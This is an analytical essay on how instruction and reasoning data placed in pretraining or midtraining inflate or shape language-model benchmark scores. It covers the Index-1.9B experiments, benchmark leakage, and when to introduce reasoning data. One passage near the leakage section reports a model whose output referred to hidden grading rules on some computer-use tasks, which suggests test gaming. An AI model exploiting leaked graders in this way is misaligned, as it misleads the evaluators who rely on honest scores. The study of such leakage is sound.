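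Instruction data in midtraining makes experiments on base models harder to interpret. Ettinger and colleagues point out that if midtraining included the test questions, reinforcement learning can appear to work even when the rewards are meaningless. For their own experiments without SFT, they removed reinforcement learning problems that overlapped with the earlier training data. A midtrained base model's score may also reflect training on instructions as well as what the model learned from ordinary text. The concern is greater when midtraining includes documents about how an AI should behave, because the base model may already have learned some of the behavior that post-training is meant to teach.

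Publishing the checkpoints from before and after midtraining largely solves this problem for outside researchers. The Allen Institute does so for Olmo 3, and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) announces checkpoints from each major stage of training for a 16-billion-parameter model trained on AMD's processors. Many developers release less. For example, Qwen3 32B, one of the models closest to Olmo 3 in performance, has no public base model, so outside researchers can't start from an earlier stage.

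## Index-1.9B and the effect on benchmark scores

Bilibili, a Chinese video platform, used its language model Index-1.9B to measure how much instruction data raises a base model's benchmark scores. The model has 1.9 billion parameters and was trained on 2.8 trillion tokens. Bilibili also released a control version, Index-1.9B-Pure, trained on data with all instruction-like text filtered out. The models date from 2024, and *Index SLM Technical Report* described the experiments behind them in July 2026. Bilibili was concerned that instruction data might inflate scores enough to make a model look like a "top student". The developers of Skywork, another Chinese model, had already noticed signs that some developers had trained base models on GSM8K questions without disclosing it.

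### The paired experiment

Bilibili trained two runs from the same checkpoint, each for 50,000 steps of the decay phase. One used natural text, with a larger share of books, papers and encyclopedias than before. The other used the same mixture plus 7 per cent instruction data. The first column of scores below is for *Index-1.9B-Constant-LR*, the released checkpoint from before the decay phase, which is probably close to where both runs began.

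| Benchmark | Before the decay phase | Natural text only | With 7% instruction data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 35.30 | 43.75 | 51.21 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 38.58 | 43.61 | 52.41 |
| CMMLU (Chinese exams) | 33.26 | 42.35 | 49.79 |
| ARC-Challenge | 32.96 | 42.75 | 59.57 |
| ARC-Easy | 48.75 | 61.61 | 78.86 |
| HellaSwag | 59.94 | 63.21 | 57.80 |
| Average of these six | 41.47 | 49.55 | 58.27 |
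| GSM8K | – | 12.81 | 28.89 |
| HumanEval (code) | – | 12.20 | 18.29 |

The decay phase seems to have added about 8 points on MMLU without any instructions, and the instruction data added another 7. The gain on ARC-Challenge was more than twice as large, and the GSM8K score more than doubled. Both runs had the same number of steps, so longer training cannot explain the difference. However, Bilibili ran each version only once, and some of the differences are small in absolute terms, such as the HumanEval gain of 10 solved problems out of 164.

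### The released models

The gap between the released models is larger. Index-1.9B-Pure averages 50.61 on the first six benchmarks, and Index-1.9B averages 64.92. Bilibili's model card, *Index-1.9B*, lists averages of 50.79 for Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and 57.51 for the 13-billion-parameter version. The Pure model therefore scores slightly below the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, while Index-1.9B, which was trained with instruction data, beats the 13-billion-parameter version by about 7 points. On GSM8K, the Pure model scored 12.59 and Index-1.9B scored 28.20, similar to the two experimental runs.

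The two comparisons give opposite results on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a short scene. Instruction data lowered the score from 63.21 to 57.80 in the experiment, but the released models score 62.63 without it and 80.69 with it. The two models without instruction data score almost the same, so nearly all of the conflict comes from the two trained with it, which differ by 23 points. The report labels the experimental checkpoints as separate from the released models. For its main results, Bilibili scores tests in two ways and reports the higher figure, which might matter here. Neither fact is enough to explain the reversal. Without HellaSwag, the models with instruction data still lead by an average of 11.6 points in the experiment and 13.6 in the released pair, so the main finding does not depend on this test.

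### How training can change one answer

One question in OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, asks whether fog is most likely in a marsh, a tundra, the plains or a desert. The table gives three reasons why a model that used to get this wrong might now correctly choose the marsh.

| Explanation | What the model trained on | What it gained | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test leakage | This question with its answer | One memorised answer | It fails a new question about why fog forms over wet ground |
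| Practice on the format | Multiple-choice questions on other subjects | The ability to express what it knew as a letter | Before this training, it already gave "a marsh" the highest probability as a written answer |
| Real learning | Text explaining that fog forms when moist air cools | New knowledge | It can now explain fog in its own words, which it could not do before |

Instruction data can have all three effects at once, so a higher score alone does not show which of them occurred.

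The evidence in the middle row depends on scoring the same question in two ways. In a multiple-choice prompt, the model sees a list of options and answers with a letter. A cloze test omits the list and compares the probabilities that the model gives to each complete answer. Small models can have trouble with the letters and often choose "A" whatever the question is. Such a model would get the fog question right by luck, because the marsh is option A.

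Even in ordinary pretraining, a model can learn a fact before it can use it in every task format. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when a model became able to use the same facts in different kinds of task. The model could complete sentences about them after about 70,000 training steps, answer open questions after 85,000, and answer multiple-choice questions after 99,000. It needed 868,000 steps to answer questions that asked for the wrong option. A multiple-choice test at 80,000 steps would therefore have missed facts that the model could already use to complete sentences.

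### Format or ability

The instruction data in Index may mainly have taught the model how to take tests. All six benchmarks behind the average require choosing among given answers, and 7 per cent of a short final stage seems too little to teach enough science to raise ARC-Challenge by 17 points. A fine-tuning study, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), makes this explanation more plausible. The researchers froze 18 models and trained only one vector per layer, which they added to the model's internal state. The vector was the same for every question, so any difference between two answers had to come from the original model. Average accuracy on 17 tasks rose from 62.0 to 74.6 per cent, as much as with a common fine-tuning method that can respond differently to each input. The test questions were new, so memorised answers cannot explain the gain.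 This suggests that task training often brings out an ability the model already has, although only three of the 18 were base models.

The other reading is that Index-1.9B gained a useful ability. GSM8K problems require several steps of arithmetic, so a model cannot solve them just by learning to pick a letter, as on a multiple-choice test. Format still affects the score somewhat, because a scoring program has to find the final answer. But practice on worked solutions may also have taught the model to work in steps, which would help with problems outside the benchmark.

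The two readings overlap, because answering a question in the form the user asked for is a useful skill, and a model that has learned it is better for someone who wants to use it immediately. But it is a mistake to treat the higher score as a measure of the model's knowledge, or of how good it will be after further training.

### Giving every model the same preparation

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) use the term "training on the test task" for the wider practice of using knowledge of the evaluation tasks when deciding how to train a model. This includes adding instruction data to pretraining and choosing web text by its effect on benchmark scores. They do not consider this cheating, and they doubt that anyone could detect or prevent it. They propose fine-tuning every model on the same task data before comparing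 the models. They compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, and the organisers let everyone train at altitude instead of banning it.

To test the remedy, they evaluated 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They divided the models at November 2023, around when developers' reports began to mention instruction data in pretraining and similar practices. They then fitted this equation to the scores:

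A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute, and r is the score from random guessing. The constant c is the log of the compute at which models begin to beat chance, and α is how quickly they improve after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of newer models at equal compute. θ was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all 56 models for three passes over the same data. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the remaining difference between the two groups was small and not statistically significant on either test. The average model moved 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and one moved 21. Qwen 1.5, whose pretraining openly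 included instruction data, had looked clearly better than Llama 2 and an older family, Pythia. After the same fine-tuning, the three families scored about the same for a given amount of pretraining compute.

They also created the gap on purpose by giving some copies of the older models one pass of task training. This produced a lead like that of the newer models, but the lead disappeared when they fine-tuned both groups. The test comes close to the follow-up that Bilibili's experiment lacked. However, the early and late training used the same examples, whereas Index-1.9B's instruction data may have covered tasks that later fine-tuning would not.

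The evidence for a format effect is strongest on multiple-choice tests. Newer models had no significant lead on ARC-Challenge or HellaSwag under cloze scoring, but had a large one when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions as multiple choice. On MMLU, the lead disappeared under cloze scoring, without any fine-tuning. Leaked questions are a less likely explanation, since changing the format should not create or remove a lead so neatly.

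The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because the fine-tuning data included about 200 million tokens of mathematics, which could teach models to solve problems as well as to present answers. The newer models' lead may therefore have reflected real skill, even though the older models caught up after fine-tuning. Their catching up suggests that early exposure gave no lasting advantage over learning the same skill later, at least on these two benchmarks. But the models differed in many other ways, and none is more recent than 2024.

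### Later tests of the remedy

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the idea to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned every model separately on each benchmark's training data, then checked whether different benchmarks ranked the models in the same order. They measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Fine-tuning raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks then put a pair of models in the same order about 88 per cent of the time, up from 76 per cent. A ranking on one task therefore better predicted rankings on other tasks, presumably including a developer's own.

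The remedy needs suitable training data, which many benchmarks lack, and the choice of data can affect the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned the same small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from different reasoning datasets, and its accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark varied by more than 16 per cent depending on the dataset. They propose reinforcement learning instead. The model first trains on a single labelled example to learn the format. It then answers each of the benchmark's own questions several times, and training rewards the most common answer, whether or not it is correct.

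Before this treatment, versions of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that other teams had fine-tuned for reasoning beat its base version by an average of 27 points. Afterwards the gap almost disappeared. The treatment included training on the test questions without their answers, but models did almost as well on a half of MATH500 that Wang and Heckel had kept out of training, which suggests that the gains did not depend mainly on having seen the questions. One model, distilled from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, kept its lead, so the method can still reveal differences between models.

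### Leaked tests in current base models

Equal fine-tuning does not correct for leakage, because it gives the other models practice but not the leaked answers. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for leaks in four recent base models across 20 benchmarks. They gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test, including the one about fog, in order and with their options and correct answers.

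They counted a test item as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including the answer. "Score without leaks" below is the average after they marked every leaked item wrong.

| Base model | OpenBookQA leaked | GSM8K leaked | HumanEval leaked | Average score | Score without leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.4% | 80.1% | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0% | 4.4% | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
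| Hy3-preview | 0% | 5.1% | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0% | 0.8% | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last. The adjustment is probably too harsh, since the model could have solved some of the leaked questions without having seen them. It can also be too lenient, because a model may have trained on a question without reproducing it word for word. New questions would give a fairer estimate than either average.

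Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) describes the model as a checkpoint from before any midtraining or post-training, and offers it as a common starting point for instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. Even a model that has not reached midtraining may not be a clean baseline. Leakage also affects post-training. Qin and colleagues found mentions of apparent hidden grading rules in the output of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro on 9 of 63 tasks in a computer-use test, compared with one task for its predecessor.

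### Choosing a base model

Bilibili applied SFT and DPO only to the version of Index-1.9B with instruction data, so nobody knows whether its lead over the Pure version would survive post-training. FineInstructions has a similar gap, because its tests favoured models that had already been trained to write answers. To find out for Index-1.9B, Bilibili would have to give both versions the same SFT and preference training and compare them on new questions. If the Pure version caught up, the early instruction data would only have provided sooner a gain that post-training provides anyway. A lasting lead would be evidence of a real benefit, but it could come from the additional instruction data rather than its timing. To separate the two, Bilibili would also have to train a copy of the Pure version on the same instruction data after the decay phase.

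The right way to compare models on a leaderboard depends on whether the chosen model will be fine-tuned. If it will be used as it is, its ordinary score is relevant, provided the test has not leaked. A developer who plans to fine-tune should train each candidate on the same sample of the intended task and test them on private questions. This takes far less compute than pretraining, although finding enough good examples can be expensive. Where this is impractical, the developer can compare how well the base models predict ordinary text, which Zhang and colleagues found to be a useful guide to performance after fine-tuning. The 14-point gap between the two Index models is not a forecast of the gap after fine-tuning both.

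## Reasoning data early or late in an 8-billion-parameter model

The Index-1.9B experiment left open whether an advantage from early data survives post-training. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) tested this for worked reasoning. At Nvidia, they pretrained four 8-billion-parameter models from scratch, one without reasoning data and three with it. They then gave all four SFT and trained two of them further with RLVR. The models with early reasoning data stayed well ahead. Akter and colleagues conclude that later training cannot make up for a lack of early reasoning data, but their experiment doesn't support a claim that strong.

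### The reasoning datasets

Each model trained on 1 trillion tokens. The baseline used only a general corpus of web pages, mathematics and code. For the other three, a fifth of the mixture was questions with worked answers, from one of these sets:

| Dataset | Size | Subjects | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large and diverse | 336 billion tokens | 56% mathematics, 17% code, 27% science and general reasoning | About 550 tokens |
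| Small and high-quality | 1.2 million examples | 71% mathematics, 21% code, 8% science | Over 10,000 tokens |
| Combined | Both of the above | Mostly the large set | – |

The large set ranges from simple questions to long dialogues, and its quality is uneven. Strong language models wrote the long solutions in the small set.

A fifth of a trillion tokens is 200 billion, but Papernotes' *Front-Loading Reasoning*, an unsigned summary of the 2026 conference version, puts the amount of reasoning data at 80 billion tokens, saying it was added only after the first 600 billion tokens of pretraining. If that is right, the experiment is closer to a very long midtraining stage than to a test of reasoning data from the start.

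Either way, the small set was at a disadvantage in pretraining. At 10,000 tokens per example, it holds about 12 billion tokens, so the model must have gone through it about 7 times to reach 80 billion tokens, or 17 times to reach 200 billion. The large set needed less than one pass. Pretraining sequences were also limited to 8,192 tokens, so a typical solution from the small set did not fit in one sequence.

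### The lead at each stage

The SFT stage used 4.8 million examples. In the table below, they came from the small set for all four models.

| Reasoning data in pretraining | After pretraining | After SFT | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 52.70 | 29.92 | 37.92 |
| Small set | 54.98 | 37.33 | – |
| Large set | 64.09 | 46.70 | – |
| Combined set | 64.07 | 50.95 | 56.66 |

The averages fall after SFT because the later tests are harder, so scores are comparable only within a column. The combined-set model led the baseline by 11.4 percentage points after pretraining, 21.0 after SFT and 18.7 after RLVR. The abstract rounds the last figure to 19 per cent, but it is a difference in percentage points. The combined-set model's score after RLVR was 49 per cent higher than the baseline's.

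Akter and colleagues describe an advantage that widens at every stage, from 9.3 points after SFT to nearly 19 after RLVR. However, the first figure averages all three early-data models and several SFT datasets, while the second is for the best model alone. Comparing the same two models on each test shows a different pattern. Each cell below gives the baseline's score first, then the combined-set model's.

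| Benchmark | After pretraining | After SFT | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 59.7 / 85.1 | 81.2 / 92.8 | 83.8 / 93.1 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 34.6 / 59.6 | 69.9 / 90.9 | 72.1 / 87.1 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | – | 8.1 / 41.9 | 12.3 / 45.2 |
| AIME 2025 | – | 11.9 / 33.1 | 16.0 / 34.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | – | 15.9 / 32.2 | 28.2 / 31.7 |
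| LiveCodeBench (programming) | – | 10.5 / 35.6 | 13.2 / 32.4 |
| MMLU | 61.7 / 65.4 | 52.1 / 73.5 | 41.1 / 72.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 32.6 / 43.6 | 39.5 / 55.5 | 36.7 / 56.9 |

On GSM8K, the gap shrank from 25 points after pretraining to 12 after SFT and 9 after RLVR. Some of that is a ceiling effect, since a model scoring 93 has little room to improve. But RLVR narrowed the gap on six of the eight tests, including both years of AIME, and widened it only on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, where the baseline got worse. Averaged over all eight, the lead fell from 20.8 points to 18.7.

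The remaining lead is very large, averaging 25 points on the two AIME tests. Akter and colleagues report an improvement of 39.32 per cent, but this does not match their published scores as either a difference in points or a relative gain. The early data clearly helped, but the results do not show its advantage growing during reinforcement learning.

### The baseline's fall on MMLU

After pretraining, the baseline scored 61.67 on MMLU, less than 4 points behind the combined-set model. Its score then fell to 52.14 during SFT and to 41.10 during RLVR, while the combined-set model finished at 72.91. Post-training may have damaged the baseline's knowledge, but some of the lost points may come from answers that the scoring program could not use.

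The appendix has some evidence for the second explanation. GPQA offers four choices, so guessing scores about 25. After SFT, the baseline scored 15.91 and the small-set model only 8.46. If the answers the models gave were at least as accurate as guesses, then more than a third of the baseline's responses and about two-thirds of the small-set model's contained no usable answer. The models had just trained on solutions of over 10,000 tokens, so they may have reached the output limit before answering.

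The baseline's MMLU score fell by almost 10 points during SFT, but its score on MMLU-Pro, which has similar questions with more answer choices, rose by 7. This also suggests that the baseline did not suffer a general loss of knowledge, which should have lowered both scores. The baseline was also poor at following checkable instructions, which often concern the form of an answer. It scored 30.59 on IFEval, compared with 49.82 for the combined-set model.

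The drop during RLVR is harder to explain. The baseline's GPQA score rose by 12 points in that stage, which suggests it may have learned to finish its answers, but its MMLU score fell by another 11, so real damage remains possible. Akter and colleagues could settle the question by reporting how many responses were cut off or had no recognisable answer. The overall result holds either way, because the combined-set model still leads by 16.9 points when MMLU is excluded.

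### Testing the catch-up hypothesis

According to the catch-up hypothesis, more intensive SFT can bring a model pretrained without reasoning data up to the level of one pretrained with it. Akter and colleagues tested this by doubling the SFT of their baseline, the model pretrained without reasoning data. Its average score rose to 34.01, still below the 37.33 of the weakest model pretrained with reasoning data. They take this as proof that the hypothesis is false.

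The preprint by Akter and colleagues overstates the gain from doubling the SFT, because it compares the resulting score of 34.01 with a baseline score of 26.62 from different SFT data. The gain over the matching score of 29.92 is 4.09 points, which is also the figure they give on Nvidia's page about the study. Doubling the SFT closed more than half of the baseline's gap with the small-set model. About three-quarters of the remaining gap came from LiveCodeBench, where the baseline scored 14.60 and the small-set model 24.76. In science, the baseline moved slightly ahead, at 40.69 to 40.00.

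One doubling cannot show where the improvement would stop. If each further doubling added 4 points, the baseline would overtake the small-set model after one more doubling but would need more than four to reach the combined-set model. The gains would probably shrink before then, so the hypothesis looks weak for the best early-data model and remains unresolved for the weakest.

All four models had the same number of pretraining tokens, but by the time SFT began, three had trained on 80 or 200 billion reasoning tokens and the baseline on none. At 10,000 tokens each, the 4.8 million SFT examples come to about 48 billion tokens, or four passes over the small set. On this estimate, the baseline trained on about 96 billion reasoning tokens with doubled SFT, and the small-set model on between 128 and 248 billion in total. The early-data models may have done better partly because they trained on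 more reasoning data.

The late data also had less power to change the model because the learning rate in SFT was 0.000005, a sixtieth of the peak rate in pretraining. A fairer test would take the finished baseline, raise the learning rate again and train it on the reasoning data used earlier for the other models, with some web text as replay. If the reasoning data kept its one-fifth share, this would need 40 to 100 per cent as much compute as the original pretraining run, which may be why nobody did it here.

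Another approach is to fix the total amount of reasoning data and change only how much of it goes into each stage. Summify's *From Next-Token Prediction to Next-Generation Intelligence*, an automated summary of a Stanford lecture that covered this work, reports that splitting the data between pretraining and SFT beat saving it all for SFT by 12 per cent on average. This is the most relevant result for deciding when to use reasoning data, but it is difficult to judge because the summary gives no scores or token counts.

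The test also omitted the last stage of training, RLVR, for the baseline with doubled SFT, so that baseline's position after SFT may not reliably predict where it would have finished. Kang et al. (2026), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, found that SFT on short examples can produce better scores at first but often leads to worse results after reinforcement learning than SFT on examples of varied length.

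### Diversity early and quality late

Akter and colleagues also recommend prioritizing diversity in the reasoning data used for pretraining and quality in the data used for SFT. In pretraining, the large, diverse set beat the small, high-quality one by 9.1 points (64.09 to 54.98), with most of the advantage in mathematics. The small set worked better in SFT, where the three models pretrained with reasoning data averaged 44.99 after training on the small set, 31.54 after training on the large one and 31.21 after training on both.

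The abstract gives the two effects as 11 and 15 per cent. These figures appear to come from comparisons with the baseline, which scored 11.4 points lower than the large-set model after pretraining and 15.1 lower than the early-data average after SFT on the small set. These comparisons measure the value of having any early reasoning data. In direct comparisons between datasets, the large set had an advantage of 9.1 points in pretraining, and the small set had an advantage of 13.5 in SFT.

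The early result does not isolate the effect of diversity, because the small set was also repeated several times and its solutions were too long for the pretraining window. In their study of rewritten web pages, Niklaus and colleagues could compare prompts on the same source text, whereas the two sets here differ in subject, source, length and number of repeats.

"Quality" in the SFT result may mean little more than answer length. To check this, Akter and colleagues fine-tuned the large-set model on only those answers in the large set that were longer than 4,096 tokens, about 2 per cent of the set.

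| SFT data for the large-set model | Average | Mathematics | Science | Code | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole large set | 32.84 | 28.38 | 35.22 | 10.16 | 57.61 |
| Twice as much from the large set | 32.99 | 23.46 | 39.65 | 11.75 | 57.10 |
| Only its long answers | 42.71 | 60.95 | 47.50 | 22.54 | 39.87 |

Selecting for length alone more than doubled the mathematics score. Long answers provide many more tokens to learn from than the same number of short ones, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because doubling the short-answer data did not help. The instruction-following score was almost 18 points lower, so a developer building a general assistant might prefer a mixture, even though long solutions gave a better average score.

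The large-set and combined-set models performed about equally well after pretraining, but the combined-set model led by 4.25 points after SFT on the small set. Akter and colleagues call this a latent effect that SFT unlocked. However, the combined-set model had already trained on the examples used in SFT, so its lead may instead have come from more passes over them. SFT on different long solutions would test which explanation is right.

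The early data did little harm to general ability. The combined-set model scored about 1 point lower than the baseline on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, but 6 points higher on RACE, a reading-comprehension test. According to Papernotes, increasing the share of reasoning data from 20 to 40 per cent raised the combined-set model's average score after pretraining from 64.07 to 67.28, so 20 per cent was probably not the best share for these tests.

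### Plain facts and chains of reasoning

Huang and colleagues, whose one-layer network learned from single facts and chains, offer a theory of how much reasoning data is best. They call a single statement an atomic fact and a combination of several facts a reasoning chain. One of their tests uses an invented world of 32 people and 32 relationships, which gives 1,024 facts. For example, Kay's assessor is McCann, and McCann's trainer is Chadwick. One chain starts from Kay and follows "assessor" and then "trainer". Its worked solution includes both facts before the answer, "Chadwick".

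Suppose the fact about McCann's trainer is held out from the chains. It still appears in training as a plain sentence, but no worked solution uses it. At test time, the model must use this fact as a step in a chain. Huang and colleagues call such a step a held transition, and it distinguishes knowing a fact from being able to reason with it. Training only on plain facts gives the model no practice in combining them, and training only on chains omits the held-out facts.

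Their finding that longer chains call for more plain facts also has a mathematical explanation. For a simplified linear network, Huang and colleagues prove that the best weight β for plain facts is close to the value that maximises

β (1 − β) · [ β + (1 − β)/(pL) ]

Here L is the number of steps in a chain, p is the share of facts that appear in chains, and 1 − β is the weight given to chains. The first factor is there because the network can learn held-out facts only from plain statements, and the second because it can learn to take the later steps only from chains. The bracket measures how well the network has learned the facts inside the chains, which it needs to learn from the chains themselves. Plain statements contribute β to this knowledge. The chains' contribution is divided by L because the loss is averaged over all the steps, and by p because the contribution is spread over more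 facts when more of them appear in chains.

The model therefore learns less about each fact from a longer chain, so plain statements of the facts need more weight. If half the facts appear in chains, the best weight for plain statements is 0.50 with two-step chains, 0.58 with four steps and 0.62 with eight.

The proof applies to a very simple network with a large number of facts, after a fixed amount of training. In the test with people and relationships, a 12-million-parameter transformer gave similar results. A mixture beat either kind of data alone in every setting. The best mixture for four-step questions had a larger share of plain facts than the best mixture for two- or three-step questions.

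### Introducing mathematical reasoning during pretraining

Huang and colleagues tested the idea on more realistic text by pretraining a 150-million-parameter version of Olmo 3 on 10 billion tokens. They mixed FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, with synthetic problems and solutions from the MathLake dataset, and measured the loss on GSM8K solutions. The loss was 1.785 with no reasoning data and fell to its lowest value, 1.608, when reasoning data made up 20 per cent of the mix. This drop means that the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 17 to 20 per cent. The benefit had almost gone at 50 per cent reasoning data, and the loss was 7.513 with reasoning data alone.

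A 20 per cent share may not be good in general. The reasoning set held only 277 million tokens. The model went through it about 7 times at 20 per cent and 36 times at 100 per cent, and this repetition probably caused much of the damage at high shares. A developer with a larger set might do well with a larger share, as the 40 per cent result for the 8-billion-parameter model suggests.

They then varied when they started adding the reasoning data. Every run lasted 10,000 steps and used the same total amount of this data, so the later they started adding it, the larger its share of the remaining training data.

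| Steps before reasoning data | Share of reasoning data afterwards | GSM8K loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1.744 |
| 2,000 | 25% | 1.754 |
| 4,000 | 33% | 1.771 |
| 6,000 | 50% | 1.853 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 2.411 |

This is a fairer test of timing than the comparison between the 8-billion-parameter models, because the total tokens and the reasoning tokens both match. Mixing in reasoning data from the beginning gave the lowest loss, and Huang and colleagues recommend doing so, in line with other work on repeated domain data.

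The advantage of starting at once was small, however. Waiting until 40 per cent of training had passed raised the loss by only 0.027. The large increases in loss came when reasoning data made up half or all of the remaining text, so they may reflect the lack of ordinary text more than the delay. The runs also used a single learning rate schedule, which can favour one position for the data over another. Huang and colleagues did not fine-tune any of these models, so the experiment does not show whether even the small advantage would last through SFT.

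### Why the two stages might want different data

*Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects in Pre- and Post-Training* (Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation for preferring broad data early and selected data late. A small transformer reads example inputs and outputs and must infer the linear rule connecting them. The inputs vary in many directions, which represent skills. Pretraining covers some directions well and others poorly, and post-training is meant to improve the neglected ones.

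SFT in this model supervises every intermediate step towards the rule. The solution closest to the pretrained model keeps the old parameters in directions absent from the SFT data and replaces them in every direction present, even faintly. The best examples are therefore concentrated in the neglected directions, where the pretrained model makes its largest errors. If the examples also include small components in well-learned directions, SFT replaces good parameters there with estimates from weak evidence. More examples then reduce the error at first but later increase it. Javanmard and colleagues found the same fall and rise in error when they trained a 9.5-million-parameter transformer on the task.

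They represent reinforcement learning as training on the final answer alone, after k steps of reasoning. Suppose pretraining covered one direction with variance s, and the new task adds variance d. Before post-training, k steps multiply the size of the model's error in that direction by about

(d/s)ᵏ

If s is 1 and d is 0.5, three steps reduce the error to an eighth. If pretraining neglected the direction, so that s is 0.1 and d is 1, three steps multiply the error by 1,000. The gradient contains powers of d/s, so training on the neglected direction needs extremely small steps to stay stable. Reinforcement learning can therefore refine a skill that the model partly has, but building one from almost nothing is difficult. Balanced pretraining makes both stages easier because it leaves no direction with a very small s.

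This gives a plausible reason to introduce many kinds of reasoning before RLVR. But the theory leaves out how reinforcement learning samples the model's own answers and reinforces the better ones. The 8-billion-parameter models also do not show the predicted pattern in RLVR. On the eight tests used after both stages, RLVR raised the baseline's average by 1.8 points and lowered the combined-set model's by 0.3.

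In the theory of Javanmard and colleagues, a good SFT example is also one that is hard for the pretrained model, whereas Akter and colleagues selected for strong teachers and long answers. Mathematics examples often meet both standards, but a long solution to an easy problem would meet only the second. Developers also cannot use the theory to work out how many examples are too many for a real language model. Doubling the baseline's SFT on the small set still improved its score, so 4.8 million long examples were not too many.

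## Reusing fine-tuning data from the start of pretraining

Nvidia had enough reasoning data to fill a fifth of a pretraining run, but a company that wants a model for its own field may have only a few hundred million tokens of suitable text. Such a company usually downloads an open model and fine-tunes it on that text. DatologyAI's *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) presents an alternative called specialized pretraining, in which developers mix the same text into pretraining from the first step, repeat it many times, and then fine-tune on it as usual.

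DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has a commercial interest in the study's results. The experiments mostly used domain text, such as music notation and mathematical proofs, rather than instruction data, although part of the chemistry text came from an instruction collection. The researchers mainly measured how well models predicted each kind of text and did not test whether the models followed requests.

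### Thirty-three passes over the same text

The researchers pretrained OLMo-1B, an earlier Allen Institute design with about 1 billion parameters, on 200 billion tokens. They ran separate experiments with three domain datasets of about 300 million tokens each: MusicPile, ChemPile and ProofPile. Domain text made up between 0 and 5 per cent of pretraining, and the rest was general text. The number of passes over the domain text is its share of pretraining times the total tokens, divided by the size of the dataset. At 5 per cent, that is 0.05 × 200 billion / 300 million, or about 33 passes. The same shares mean far more repetition for a smaller dataset:

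| Share of pretraining | 300 million tokens | 30 million tokens | 3 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7 passes | 7 | 67 |
| 1% | 7 | 67 | 667 |
| 2% | 13 | 133 | 1,333 |
| 5% | 33 | 333 | 3,333 |

The researchers fine-tuned each model on the domain text until its test loss stopped falling, usually after about five passes, and tuned the learning rate separately for each one. A shortage of late training is therefore unlikely to explain the results, although it was a plausible explanation in Nvidia's reasoning experiment.

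| Domain | Loss after fine-tuning, compared with ordinary pretraining | Reduction in pretraining tokens needed for the same loss | Share of the gap to a 3B model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MusicPile | 2.0% lower | 1.75 times | 81% |
| ProofPile | 1.5% lower | 1.56 times | 133% |
| ChemPile | 0.8% lower | 1.40 times | 23% |

These differences in loss are small. If a model's loss were 1.5, a 2 per cent reduction would raise the typical probability of the correct token from 22.3 to 23.0 per cent. The reduction in tokens looks larger because loss falls slowly late in training. On MusicPile, a specialized model needed about 114 billion tokens to match an ordinary one trained on 200 billion. With a 2 per cent share of fine-tuning data, accuracy rose by up to 6 points on multiple-choice mathematics and up to 4 on music theory.

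The last column compares the 1-billion-parameter specialized model with a 3-billion-parameter model that had ordinary pretraining and the same fine-tuning. On proofs, the small model beat the large one by a third of the original gap between the two sizes. DatologyAI describes this as beating the larger model by 33 per cent, which is a much bigger claim.

Specialized models also forgot less general text during fine-tuning, because they began with a lower domain loss and fine-tuning had less to change. Replay, which mixes general text into the fine-tuning data, did not give the same benefit. A specialized model fine-tuned without replay still did better on the domain than an ordinary model fine-tuned with 10 per cent general text mixed in.

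### Why general text limits overfitting

A model overfits when it memorises its training examples and gets worse at predicting new ones. At a 2 per cent share, a pretraining batch of about 4.2 million tokens contains only about 84,000 from the domain. The rest is general text, whose effect on the update can offset the part that helps the model memorise a particular tune. The model then sees that tune again only after about 3,600 more batches. In fine-tuning, every token comes from the domain, so there is no general text to offset memorisation.

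The training and test losses support this explanation. A model pretrained with 33 passes over MusicPile overfitted less during fine-tuning than one that had not been trained on the data before.

Independent work also finds that mixing makes repetition safer. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, report more than 2,000 training runs at Apple that combined a scarce dataset with plentiful general text. The best number of passes rose with the length of training and reached 15 to 20, whereas the usual advice for repeating an entire corpus is to stop at about four. They count r passes over D tokens as equivalent to this many fresh tokens:

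D · [ 1 + r₁ (1 − e^(−(r−1)/r₁)) ]

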